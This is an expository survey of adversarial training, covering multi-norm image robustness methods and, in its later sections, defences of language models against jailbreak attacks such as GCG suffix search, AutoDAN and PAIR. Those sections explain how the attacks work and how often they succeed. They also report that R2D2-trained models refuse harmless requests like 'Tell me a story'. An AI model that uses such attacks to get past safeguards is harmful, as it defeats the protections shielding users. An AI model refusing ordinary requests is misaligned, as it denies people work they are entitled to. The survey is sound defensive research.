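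A network that has lost its robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations also lacks robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of a large enough radius. Teymourian and colleagues' failed FGSM network had 0.19% accuracy under PGD at 3/255. Those perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most $\sqrt{3072}\times3/255\approx0.65$, so an ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.66 could use every one of them. The network's ℓ2 robustness at that radius is therefore also close to zero.

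For healthy networks, transfer could be better or worse. N-FGSM trains on perturbations with a typical length of about 2.7 on CIFAR-10, while PGD's never exceed 1.74 at the same radius. N-FGSM's longer perturbations might protect better against large ℓ2 changes, or they might fit the network more closely to noise spread over the whole image and offer no protection against changes concentrated in a few pixels. Testing the networks from the FastAT Benchmark with ℓ2, ℓ1 and spatial attacks would be a good way to find out, since Pan and Yao trained them all under the same conditions.

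## What does it cost to train against several kinds at once?

Training against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations together can take about as long as training against one of them. On CIFAR-10, it raises union accuracy from at most 22% to between 40% and 45%. However, the network is up to 11 points less robust under each norm than a network trained on that norm alone, and it usually makes more errors on clean images.

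To raise union accuracy, training has to solve the usual min-max problem with the union of the three allowed sets, $\mathcal S_1\cup\mathcal S_2\cup\mathcal S_\infty$, as the threat model. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is lower if the attacks succeed on different images. A network with 50% accuracy under each of two attacks has a union accuracy of 50% if both attacks succeed on the same images, and 0% if each succeeds on a different half of the images.

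Most of the results below are for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ1 radius of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

### The worst attack, all of them or one at random

With three ten-step attacks, the basic strategies take the following numbers of passes per weight update:

- **Worst attack, 31 passes.** Run all three attacks on every image and train on the perturbation with the highest loss. The attacks take 30 passes and the weight update takes one.
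- **All attacks, 33 passes.** Run all three attacks and train on all three perturbed copies of the image, each of which needs its own pass for the weight update.
- **Random attack, 11 passes.** Pick one norm at random for each batch, and run only that attack.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports times for these strategies on the same network. An epoch took 466 seconds with the worst attack, 479 with all attacks and 161 with a random one, compared with 151 for ℓ∞ training alone. These times are roughly proportional to the number of attacks each strategy runs.

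Only the worst-attack strategy directly targets the worst case over all three sets. Training on all attacks gives perturbations that the network already resists the same weight as the others, and training on a randomly chosen attack often misses the worst one for the image.

### Multi steepest descent

Multi steepest descent (MSD), from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merges the three searches into one attack. Each step works as follows:

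1. Compute the input gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take three trial steps from there. The ℓ∞ step uses the gradient's signs, the ℓ2 step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the ℓ1 step changes only the entries with the largest gradients.
3. Project each trial onto the allowed set for its norm.
4. Keep the trial with the highest loss.

The perturbation can switch from one norm to another during the search, which three separate attacks can't do. The trials share one gradient, so each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each. That is about twice the work of an ordinary step, which is consistent with Croce and Hein's timing of 306 seconds per epoch.

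In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, MSD reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for training on all attacks and 34.9% for training on the worst attack. MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the MSD settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for the worst-attack strategy gave more than 40%.

But when Croce and Hein trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, MSD and the worst-attack strategy did about equally well (43.9% and 44.0%). The earlier gap may have come from a weak ℓ1 attack in training. Maini and colleagues' network trained on ℓ1 perturbations alone had 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, whereas Croce and Hein's had 59.5%. A weak ℓ1 attack would hurt the worst-attack strategy because the ℓ1 perturbations would rarely have the highest loss, so the network would rarely train on them.

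### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein's method leaves out the ℓ2 attack because a network that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks may also resist ℓ2 attacks. This is easy to prove for a linear classifier.

Suppose the classifier has weights $w$, and its score for an image is above the decision threshold by $M$. An ℓ1 attack can lower the score by at most $\epsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$, by using its whole allowance on the entry with the largest weight. An ℓ∞ attack can lower it by $\epsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|$, and an ℓ2 attack with radius $r$ by $r\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. These quantities are related by

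$$\sum_i w_i^2\ \le\ \max_i|w_i|\,\cdot\,\sum_i|w_i| .$$

If neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by more than $M$, the right-hand side is at most $M^2/(\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty)$. The ℓ2 attack can then lower the score by at most $rM/\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$, which is no more than $M$ as long as

$$r\le\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}=\sqrt{12\times 8/255}\approx0.61 .$$

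This is above the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. (Croce and Hein give the limit as 0.6178.)

Deep networks aren't linear, and without linearity, resisting both attacks guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.22. To test whether this limit or the linear one better describes real networks, Croce and Hein trained networks with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii, chosen so that the linear limit stayed the same while the nonlinear limit ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' ℓ2 robustness hardly varied, as the linear argument predicts.

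Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) therefore runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. It keeps a running average of the network's error rate under each and chooses attack $p$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1+\text{err}_\infty}.$$

If the network gets 60% of images wrong under ℓ1 attacks and 40% wrong under ℓ∞ attacks, E-AT uses the ℓ1 attack for 60% of the batches. With ten-step attacks, each update takes 11 passes, and Croce and Hein measured 160 seconds per epoch.

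E-AT can also quickly fine-tune a network that already resists attacks in one norm. Three epochs of fine-tuning, which took about eight minutes, raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 7.7% to 42.2%. Full training with E-AT from random weights reached 42.4%. Fine-tuning with MSD or the worst attack reached 42.6% and 42.2%, respectively, but took two to three times as long.

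On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 58.0%. The starting network has to be robust already, since fine-tuning an ordinary network gave poor robustness and low clean accuracy.

### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, noticed that one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 perturbations destroys much of a network's ℓ∞ robustness. Their method tries to keep both kinds at once. At the usual radii, it does the following for each batch:

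1. Compute an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation for every image.
2. Compute the loss on whichever of the two is worse.
3. Take the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, and add a penalty if its output under the ℓ1 attack is different.

The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_j p_{\infty,j}\,\log\frac{p_{\infty,j}}{p_{1,j}},$$

where $p_{\infty,j}$ and $p_{1,j}$ are the network's probabilities for class $j$ under the two attacks. It is zero when they match, and large when the ℓ1 attack makes a class much less probable than it was under the ℓ∞ attack.

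When training from random weights, RAMP also uses ordinary training to protect clean accuracy. In each epoch it trains two copies of the network, one on clean images and one on perturbed images. For each layer it then measures the cosine $c$ between the two copies' weight changes and applies

$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,\Delta_{\text{perturbed}}+\tfrac12\max(c,0)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} .$$

Ordinary training therefore contributes only in layers where it moves the weights in a similar direction to adversarial training. It adds only about 6 seconds to a 78-second epoch in Jiang and Singh's single-norm test.

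With two ten-step attacks, RAMP takes roughly 23 passes per update. Jiang and Singh also report that it needs more computation than E-AT but less than the worst-attack strategy. With $\lambda=5$, its union accuracy was 44.6%, against 44.0% for worst-attack training. That gap is no larger than the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points, and Jiang and Singh copied the older methods' scores from Croce and Hein. With $\lambda=2$, RAMP also reached 44.0%, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that of worst-attack training.

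RAMP has a clearer advantage over E-AT in fine-tuning. On XCiT-S, an ImageNet classifier, RAMP reached 29.1% union accuracy and E-AT reached 23.4%, although E-AT's clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

Jiang and Singh also raised the ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 to 1.5, beyond the 0.61 that training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ covers. With training from random weights, E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for worst-attack training and 37.1% for RAMP, which was now trained on the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. E-AT is a good choice only when the ℓ2 radius is small enough for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training to cover.

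### What the network loses on each norm

The table compares PreActResNet-18 networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10. The scores are from Croce and Hein, except RAMP's. The times are from fine-tuning the same kind of network, and the pass counts are for ten attack steps.

| Training attack | Passes | Seconds per epoch | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 11 | 151 | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
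| ℓ2 only | 11 | – | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ1 only | 11 | – | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Random | 11 | 161 | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| All | 33 | 479 | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst | 31 | 466 | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | about 21 | 306 | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 11 | 160 | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
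| RAMP, λ = 5 | about 23 | – | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Compared with the specialist in each norm, the network trained on the worst attack loses 2.4 points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 2.7 under ℓ2 and 10.9 under ℓ1. With E-AT, the drops are more even, at 5.1, 2.3 and 6.5 points. The worst-attack network's clean accuracy is also 3.6 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist's and 8.5 lower than the ℓ2 specialist's.

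For all the networks trained on several norms, union accuracy is within 2 points of ℓ∞ accuracy. Almost every image misclassified under some attack is also misclassified under the ℓ∞ attack, so the main way to raise union accuracy at these radii is to keep more ℓ∞ robustness. Switching from E-AT to the worst-attack strategy does this and gains 1.6 points, but training takes about three times as long.

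A network that starts out very robust can lose more accuracy against a single kind of attack. E-AT raised the union accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-70-16, from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. If attackers can make only small ℓ∞ changes, this training leaves the network less robust.

Training on several norms also helps against unfamiliar attacks. Croce and Hein tested larger networks on eight attacks not used in their training, including stickers, picture frames, fog and snow. Union accuracy was 15.9% for E-AT, 15.3% for the worst-attack strategy and 8.6% for the best network trained on a single norm.

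### Choosing among many attacks

Running every attack becomes impractical as the number of attacks grows. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks. Running all of them took 47,241 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 2,387 seconds for a random attack.

Wang and colleagues argue that training on one attack at a time is unstable because the weights can drift too far in the direction that suits that attack. Suppose training on one attack changes the weights by a distance $d$. The average loss over all attacks then changes by about

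$$-\|g\|\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\,d^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between $g$ and the gradient for the chosen attack, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. A short move helps if the gradients roughly agree. Beyond $d=2\|g\|\cos\psi/\lambda_{\max}$, the curvature term can outweigh the benefit, and if the gradients conflict there is no safe distance. A random strategy sometimes picks the same attack several times in a row, which makes long moves more likely.

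Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best. Each attack gets a reward $R_v$ with two parts. One measures how fast the loss under attack $v$ has been falling when training uses that attack. The other gives attack $v$ a share of the credit or blame for changes in the losses under other attacks. CAS then picks attacks with probability proportional to a user-chosen importance weight times

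$$e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ counts how often training has used attack $v$, $N$ is the total count and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours attacks that training has rarely used, whose rewards are out of date.

CAS took 2,408 seconds, almost the same as choosing an attack at random. Its weighted average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.79%, compared with 51.41% for random choice and 51.50% for E-AT, but these differences were no larger than the spread between runs. The gain was larger on SVHN, where CAS reached 57.76%, random choice 55.91% and E-AT 56.32%. CAS also had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets tested.

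The evidence for greater stability is weaker. The standard deviation across five CIFAR-10 runs was 0.35 points for CAS, 0.40 for random choice, and only 0.15 for cycling through the attacks in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues also report average accuracy instead of union accuracy, and an average can stay high even if one attack almost always succeeds.

### Adding an attack after deployment

A developer may learn of a new attack after deploying a classifier. Fine-tuning on that attack alone is quick, but the network may lose its robustness to the old ones.

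Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, reduce this forgetting with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\Big].$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of perturbed images that the current attack allows. If neither of two attacks can move the logits far from their clean values, the losses under both attacks must be close to the clean loss, and so to each other. The theoretical bound requires the logits to stay close to their clean values under both attacks, but the penalty acts only on the attack in use, so it isn't guaranteed to help against others. To save time, a single gradient step approximates the maximum.

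Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 attacks, then added a spatial attack, an ℓ∞ attack and a recolouring attack, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each. The table shows how much of the earlier robustness remained when they fine-tuned only on the newest attack.

| Robustness measured | Before the update | After, no penalty | Before the update | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
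| ℓ2, when adding spatial | 69.70% | 45.45% | 69.84% | 62.22% |
| Spatial, when adding ℓ∞ | 54.50% | 11.17% | 61.50% | 47.33% |
| Spatial, when adding recolouring | 11.17% | 3.93% | 47.33% | 25.77% |

The penalty slows the forgetting but doesn't stop it. After training on all four attacks, union accuracy was 19.20% with the penalty and 2.49% without it. Continuing to train on the old attacks worked better. Fine-tuning on all known attacks, using E-AT's rule to choose among them, gave a union accuracy of 34.92% with the penalty and 29.44% without it.

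The penalty also helped before the network was trained on the other attacks. After training on ℓ2 attacks alone, accuracy under the spatial attack was 48.23% with the penalty and 2.08% without it. However, the penalty increased initial training time from 8.7 hours to 17.2.

The penalised version with E-AT's rule took 26.9 hours, including the three updates. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks took 61.1 hours and reached 37.44% union accuracy. Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned on the worst known attack without the penalty, which took 26.8 hours in total and reached 36.02%, a higher union accuracy than the penalised version. The penalised version had 4 points more clean accuracy and adapted faster to a new attack, with the last update taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than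 fine-tuning.

### Why one-step attacks are harder in the ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms

Croce and Hein, Jiang and Singh, and Dai and colleagues all trained their CIFAR-10 networks on ten-step attacks. A one-step version of E-AT would need two passes per update instead of 11, but the ℓ1 attack makes this difficult.

An ℓ∞ attack can change every entry of the image, so it uses a single gradient only to decide which way to move each one. An ℓ1 or ℓ0 attack also has to choose which entries to change. For a linear loss, the best ℓ1 step puts the whole change on the entry with the largest gradient, but each entry must stay within the brightness range, so using the full radius of 12 requires changing at least 12 entries. The gradient at the starting image may rank these entries badly, and a one-step attack cannot correct the choice.

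Under an ℓ0 limit, an attack can also leave the allowed set by moving in a straight line between two allowed perturbations. With a radius of 1, for example, it may change either the first entry or the second, but the average of those two changes alters both.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes an ℓ1 method, Fast-EG-ℓ1. One-step ℓ1 training collapses when the network overfits to perturbations that change only a few entries. Fast-EG-ℓ1 chooses its step by Euclidean distance instead of picking out individual entries, which should spread the change across more of them. A network that Zhong and colleagues trained this way didn't collapse.

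In one study of ℓ0 attacks, the attacker could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The networks were tested with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of strong ℓ0 attacks. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with a 20-step attack and 0.0% after training with a one-step attack.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues shrank the one-step perturbations by different amounts. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, compared with 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% on full-size perturbations. If the network had fitted only one size of change, as in the ℓ∞ case, smaller changes to the same pixels should have fooled it often. Since Sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, the one-step attack must have been choosing the wrong pixels. This explains why adjusting the step size or keeping the loss close to linear doesn't solve the problem.

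Letting the attack change more pixels during training makes it more likely to include the harmful ones, but it also disrupts training. With 120 pixels, clean accuracy dropped to 32.5% and robust accuracy was still zero. A small change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful, and the weight gradient then jumps. In Zhong and colleagues' analysis, the jump can be larger when the old and new perturbations are farther apart, and they can be much farther apart under ℓ0 than under the other norms.

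Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the loss in two ways:

- Soft labels give some probability to classes other than the correct one, based on a running average of the network's own earlier predictions. This lowers the bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights.
- A trade-off loss, $(1-\alpha)L(x)+\alpha L(x+\delta)$, mixes the clean and perturbed losses. It multiplies the part of the jump that depends on the perturbations by $\alpha$, which is at most 1.

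Soft labels mattered more than the trade-off loss. When each was added to one-step training on its own, soft labels gave 29.3% robust accuracy, while the trade-off loss gave 2.6% and didn't prevent the collapse. TRADES, which combines both, gave 31.0%. Adding the running-average labels raised this to 61.4%, and adding N-FGSM's noise raised it to 63.0%.

Fast-LS-ℓ0, a one-step method, trained in 50 minutes. Training with a 20-step TRADES attack and the same soft labels and noise took 5 hours 22 minutes and reached 65.5% robust accuracy, with almost the same clean accuracy (82.2% against 82.5%). Without the soft labels and noise, 20-step TRADES was slightly less robust than Fast-LS-ℓ0, at 61.7%, but classified 89.8% of clean images correctly.

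## Does the trade-off hold for text classifiers and language models?

For text, a slow attack can take more than a hundred times as much computation as a fast one. Training with the fast attack still seems to sacrifice little robustness, but the evidence is weaker than for images. The most direct test used only 40 harmful requests, and training made most of the models noticeably less useful.

### Why a gradient step doesn't produce a sentence

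A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, and does the rest of its computation on these vectors. Training software can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors, but a small step along that gradient doesn't produce the vectors of another sentence. Suppose each vector had only two entries, with "good" at (1, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.1 might move "good" to (0.94, 0.28), which isn't the vector of any word.

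An attacker who needs real text therefore has to search for it. Many test attacks append a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token suffixes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, narrows the search by using the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements at each step. It then runs the model on many of them and keeps the best. Because the gradient only identifies candidates, one step can take hundreds of forward computations.

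Training can therefore use either fast perturbations of the vectors or a slow search over real tokens.

### Perturbing the word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, chose to perturb the vectors. Their method works as follows:

1. Rescale the word vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1, counting each word as often as it occurs in the training text.
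2. Join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long list $s$.
3. Run one pass to compute $g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s)$, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class $y$.
4. Set the perturbation to $r=-\epsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of the loss at $s$ and the loss at $s+r$.

Step 4 is the ℓ2 version of FGSM. Without step 1, the network could make a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ insignificant by learning very long word vectors.

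Miyato and colleagues wanted higher accuracy on ordinary text. They say the method isn't intended as a defence, because the perturbed vectors match no words and an attacker presumably has no access to the vectors. They also tried a variant that uses the perturbation that most changes the network's own output. This requires no labels, so the network can also train on unlabelled text. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the variant reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones in every comparison.

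Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, extended the method to several steps, using the idea behind "free" training that a single backward pass can yield both gradients. For each batch, FreeLB does the following:

1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta$ of the word vectors.
2. Run a pass at the current $\delta$, and collect both the weight gradient and the gradient with respect to $\delta$.
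3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance $\alpha$ along its gradient, and project it back if its Euclidean length exceeds $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ passes.
5. Update the weights once, using the average of the $K$ weight gradients.

Each update takes $K$ passes, one fewer than with PGD-$K$, and the network learns from every intermediate perturbation. The weights stay fixed during the attack, so the perturbation doesn't go out of date as it does in "free" training.

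Adversarial training of language models also has to account for dropout, which is often used in fine-tuning. Dropout switches off a random set of units in each pass, so each attack step would target a slightly different network. FreeLB keeps the same units off for all $K$ steps. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised the median score from 69.31 to 71.12.

FreeLB also improved results on ordinary text, raising the overall score of the language model BERT-base on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The table compares three ways of fine-tuning a larger model, RoBERTa-large. The last three columns show the median increase in loss from a 2,000-step attack on the word vectors, measured on texts that all three fine-tuned models classify correctly.

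| Task | Score, ordinary | Score, PGD | Score, FreeLB | Rise in loss, ordinary | Rise in loss, PGD | Rise in loss, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 86.69 | 87.41 | 89.21 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 69.91 | 70.84 | 71.40 | 0.0006 | 0.0128 | 0.0001 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 91.67 | 91.17 | 91.17 | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

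FreeLB gave the smallest rise on all three tasks, so the method with fewer passes was also more robust. But these attacks perturb vectors, so the results don't show whether FreeLB protects against changes to the words.

### What does a vector perturbation correspond to in text?

Someone who can only type text can't carry out this attack, because no sentence produces the perturbed vectors. Zhu and colleagues call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who changes text, because it can move vectors in ways that changing words can't. But for word substitutions, this is true only if the radius is large enough to reach the substitute. In the example above, "good" and "fine" are about 0.45 apart, so a radius of 0.1 doesn't include the swap. The perturbation also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it can't represent an added suffix at any radius.

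Small vector perturbations have one advantage over word changes, which is that they presumably leave a sentence's meaning intact. Replacing a single word can reverse the meaning and so change the correct label. Zhu and colleagues note that it is unclear how to find replacements that preserve the label without asking people to check them.

Training on perturbed vectors therefore protects against attacks that use real text only if robustness transfers from one threat model to another, as it partly does between perturbation norms for images.

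### Replacing the word search when training language models

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested this transfer on chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if it gets the model to comply. The attack therefore aims for a particular harmful reply rather than any error.

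Their first method, CAT, uses the loss

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $\hat y$ a harmful reply, and $f$ the probability the model assigns to a reply. The attack takes ten steps to find the $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely. The first two terms then make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third term trains the model on ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, because otherwise it might learn to refuse everything.

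Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a copy from before training. Let $h$ be the increase in the refusal's log-probability minus the increase in the harmful reply's. CAPO minimises $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$, so training moves $h$ towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is $h=2$, at which the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is about 7.4 times what it was before training.

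They compared CAT and CAPO with R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues (2024) that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2's attack takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward computations per example, while the vector attack takes 10 of each, a 128-fold difference in total. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed 299 times as many computations as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT. These ratios are larger mainly because CAT and CAPO also trained on fewer perturbed requests.

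The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. GCG adds a suffix to the prompt, while AutoDAN and PAIR rewrite it. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10, and "harmless answered" is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Model and training | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
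| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(For R2D2 under PAIR, the text of the paper gives 40% instead of 60%.)

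Training on vectors clearly protects against suffixes, even though the threat model doesn't include them. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no attack left GCG's success rate almost unchanged, so the improvement comes from the perturbations. Protection against rewritten prompts is less reliable. CAT hardly helped Mistral-7B against PAIR and didn't help Phi-3-mini at all.

With only 40 requests, small differences mean little. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

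Every model in the table lost conversational quality, and Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score fell by almost a quarter with CAT. Some models also refused harmless requests. R2D2 refused requests such as "Tell me a story" because the harmful training requests are mostly phrased as commands, and it had partly learned to refuse that style. Xhonneux and colleagues find far fewer refusals with their own methods, but this depends on the test. On 5,700 multiple-choice knowledge questions, Zephyr-7B with CAT did only somewhat better than R2D2, with 217 refusals against 308, while Phi-3-mini with CAPO refused 2.

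They also checked for gradient masking by removing the limit on the vector attack. The attack then succeeded on every model, as it should when gradients are useful.

A further test reduced the vector attack from ten steps to one, with a step as long as the radius. After one-step CAPO training, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests to the small model Gemma-2B, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training and 70% before either. The first two figures represent only 3 and 7 requests, so the one-step model wasn't clearly more robust. It lost slightly more on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks (between 2.5 and 5.0 points, against 1.4 to 4.4). The one-step model didn't collapse, and GCG differs enough from the training attack that a collapse would probably have shown. But results from one model and one test attack don't establish that one-step training of language models is generally safe.

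Xhonneux and colleagues also suggest testing with vector attacks instead of GCG to save compute, because the losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma-2B.

### Combining real prompts with vector perturbations

A ball of vectors around the original request doesn't contain thorough rewrites of it, which may be why CAT did poorly against PAIR on two models. *MixAT* (2025) centres the ball on a rewritten request instead. A paraphrasing attack first rewrites the request in real words, and a gradient attack then perturbs the vectors of the result. To save time, training does this only with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise perturbs the vectors of the original request.

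The paraphrase makes a large change in wording that the gradient attack could not, while the gradient attack does most of the optimisation with little computation. A variant called DualAT applies the two separately and adds the loss on paraphrases to the loss on vector perturbations.

The theory is less developed than the methods. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies vector training using the theory of in-context learning, which describes how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It gives the same practical reason for perturbing vectors, which is that finding strong prompts takes a lot of computation, while PGD on the vectors is fast.

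### Larger classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

Searching over real tokens is still practical if training reuses the results. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews, and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. An attack could add 10 or 25 tokens but couldn't alter the original text. It succeeded if the model classified the original text correctly but misclassified it once the tokens were added.

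Larger size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts with GCG, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
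2. Draw 1,000 texts, at most 800 from the pool and the rest from the clean training set. Favour pool texts that are recent or have a high loss.
3. Train on these texts and begin the next round with a stronger attack. GCG takes 8 steps at first and 64 by the end.

Each GCG step tests 128 candidates, so a 64-step attack takes about 8,200 forward computations per text. The pool makes this practical, as stored perturbations do for images.

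On several tasks, five rounds lowered GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike with images. This may be because the attack only adds tokens, so the input still contains all the original text needed to classify it.

Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. When computation for training is limited, a small model is therefore the better choice for robustness, provided that it is accurate enough on the task.

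Howe and colleagues also tested whether the robustness transferred to attacks the classifiers hadn't trained on. RandomToken, in the last row, adds ten random tokens and keeps trying new ones. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time and is weaker than GCG.

| Training attack | Test attack | Did robustness transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes, at every size |
| GCG | BEAST | Yes, at every size |
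| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens 90% of the way through | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG, tokens at the end | GCG, tokens at the start | Not reliably at any size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Slightly for small models, hardly for large ones |

As with images, a different kind of change can defeat the training. Here, moving the same number of tokens from the end of the text to the beginning was enough. (The test with tokens at the start ran with only one random seed because it takes so much computation.)

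The last row shows the risk of training against a weak attack. RandomToken training lowered GCG's success rate against small models only from above 95% to below 75%. This result is little evidence about vector perturbations, because they use gradients and RandomToken doesn't.

Howe and colleagues also asked whether a defender can keep up with an attacker who has more computation. They found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute $\kappa$, and fitted the success rate $\rho$ with

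$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b .$$

When $\rho$ is small, it grows roughly as $\kappa^a$. If $a$ were 0.5, for example, four times as much compute would double the success rate.

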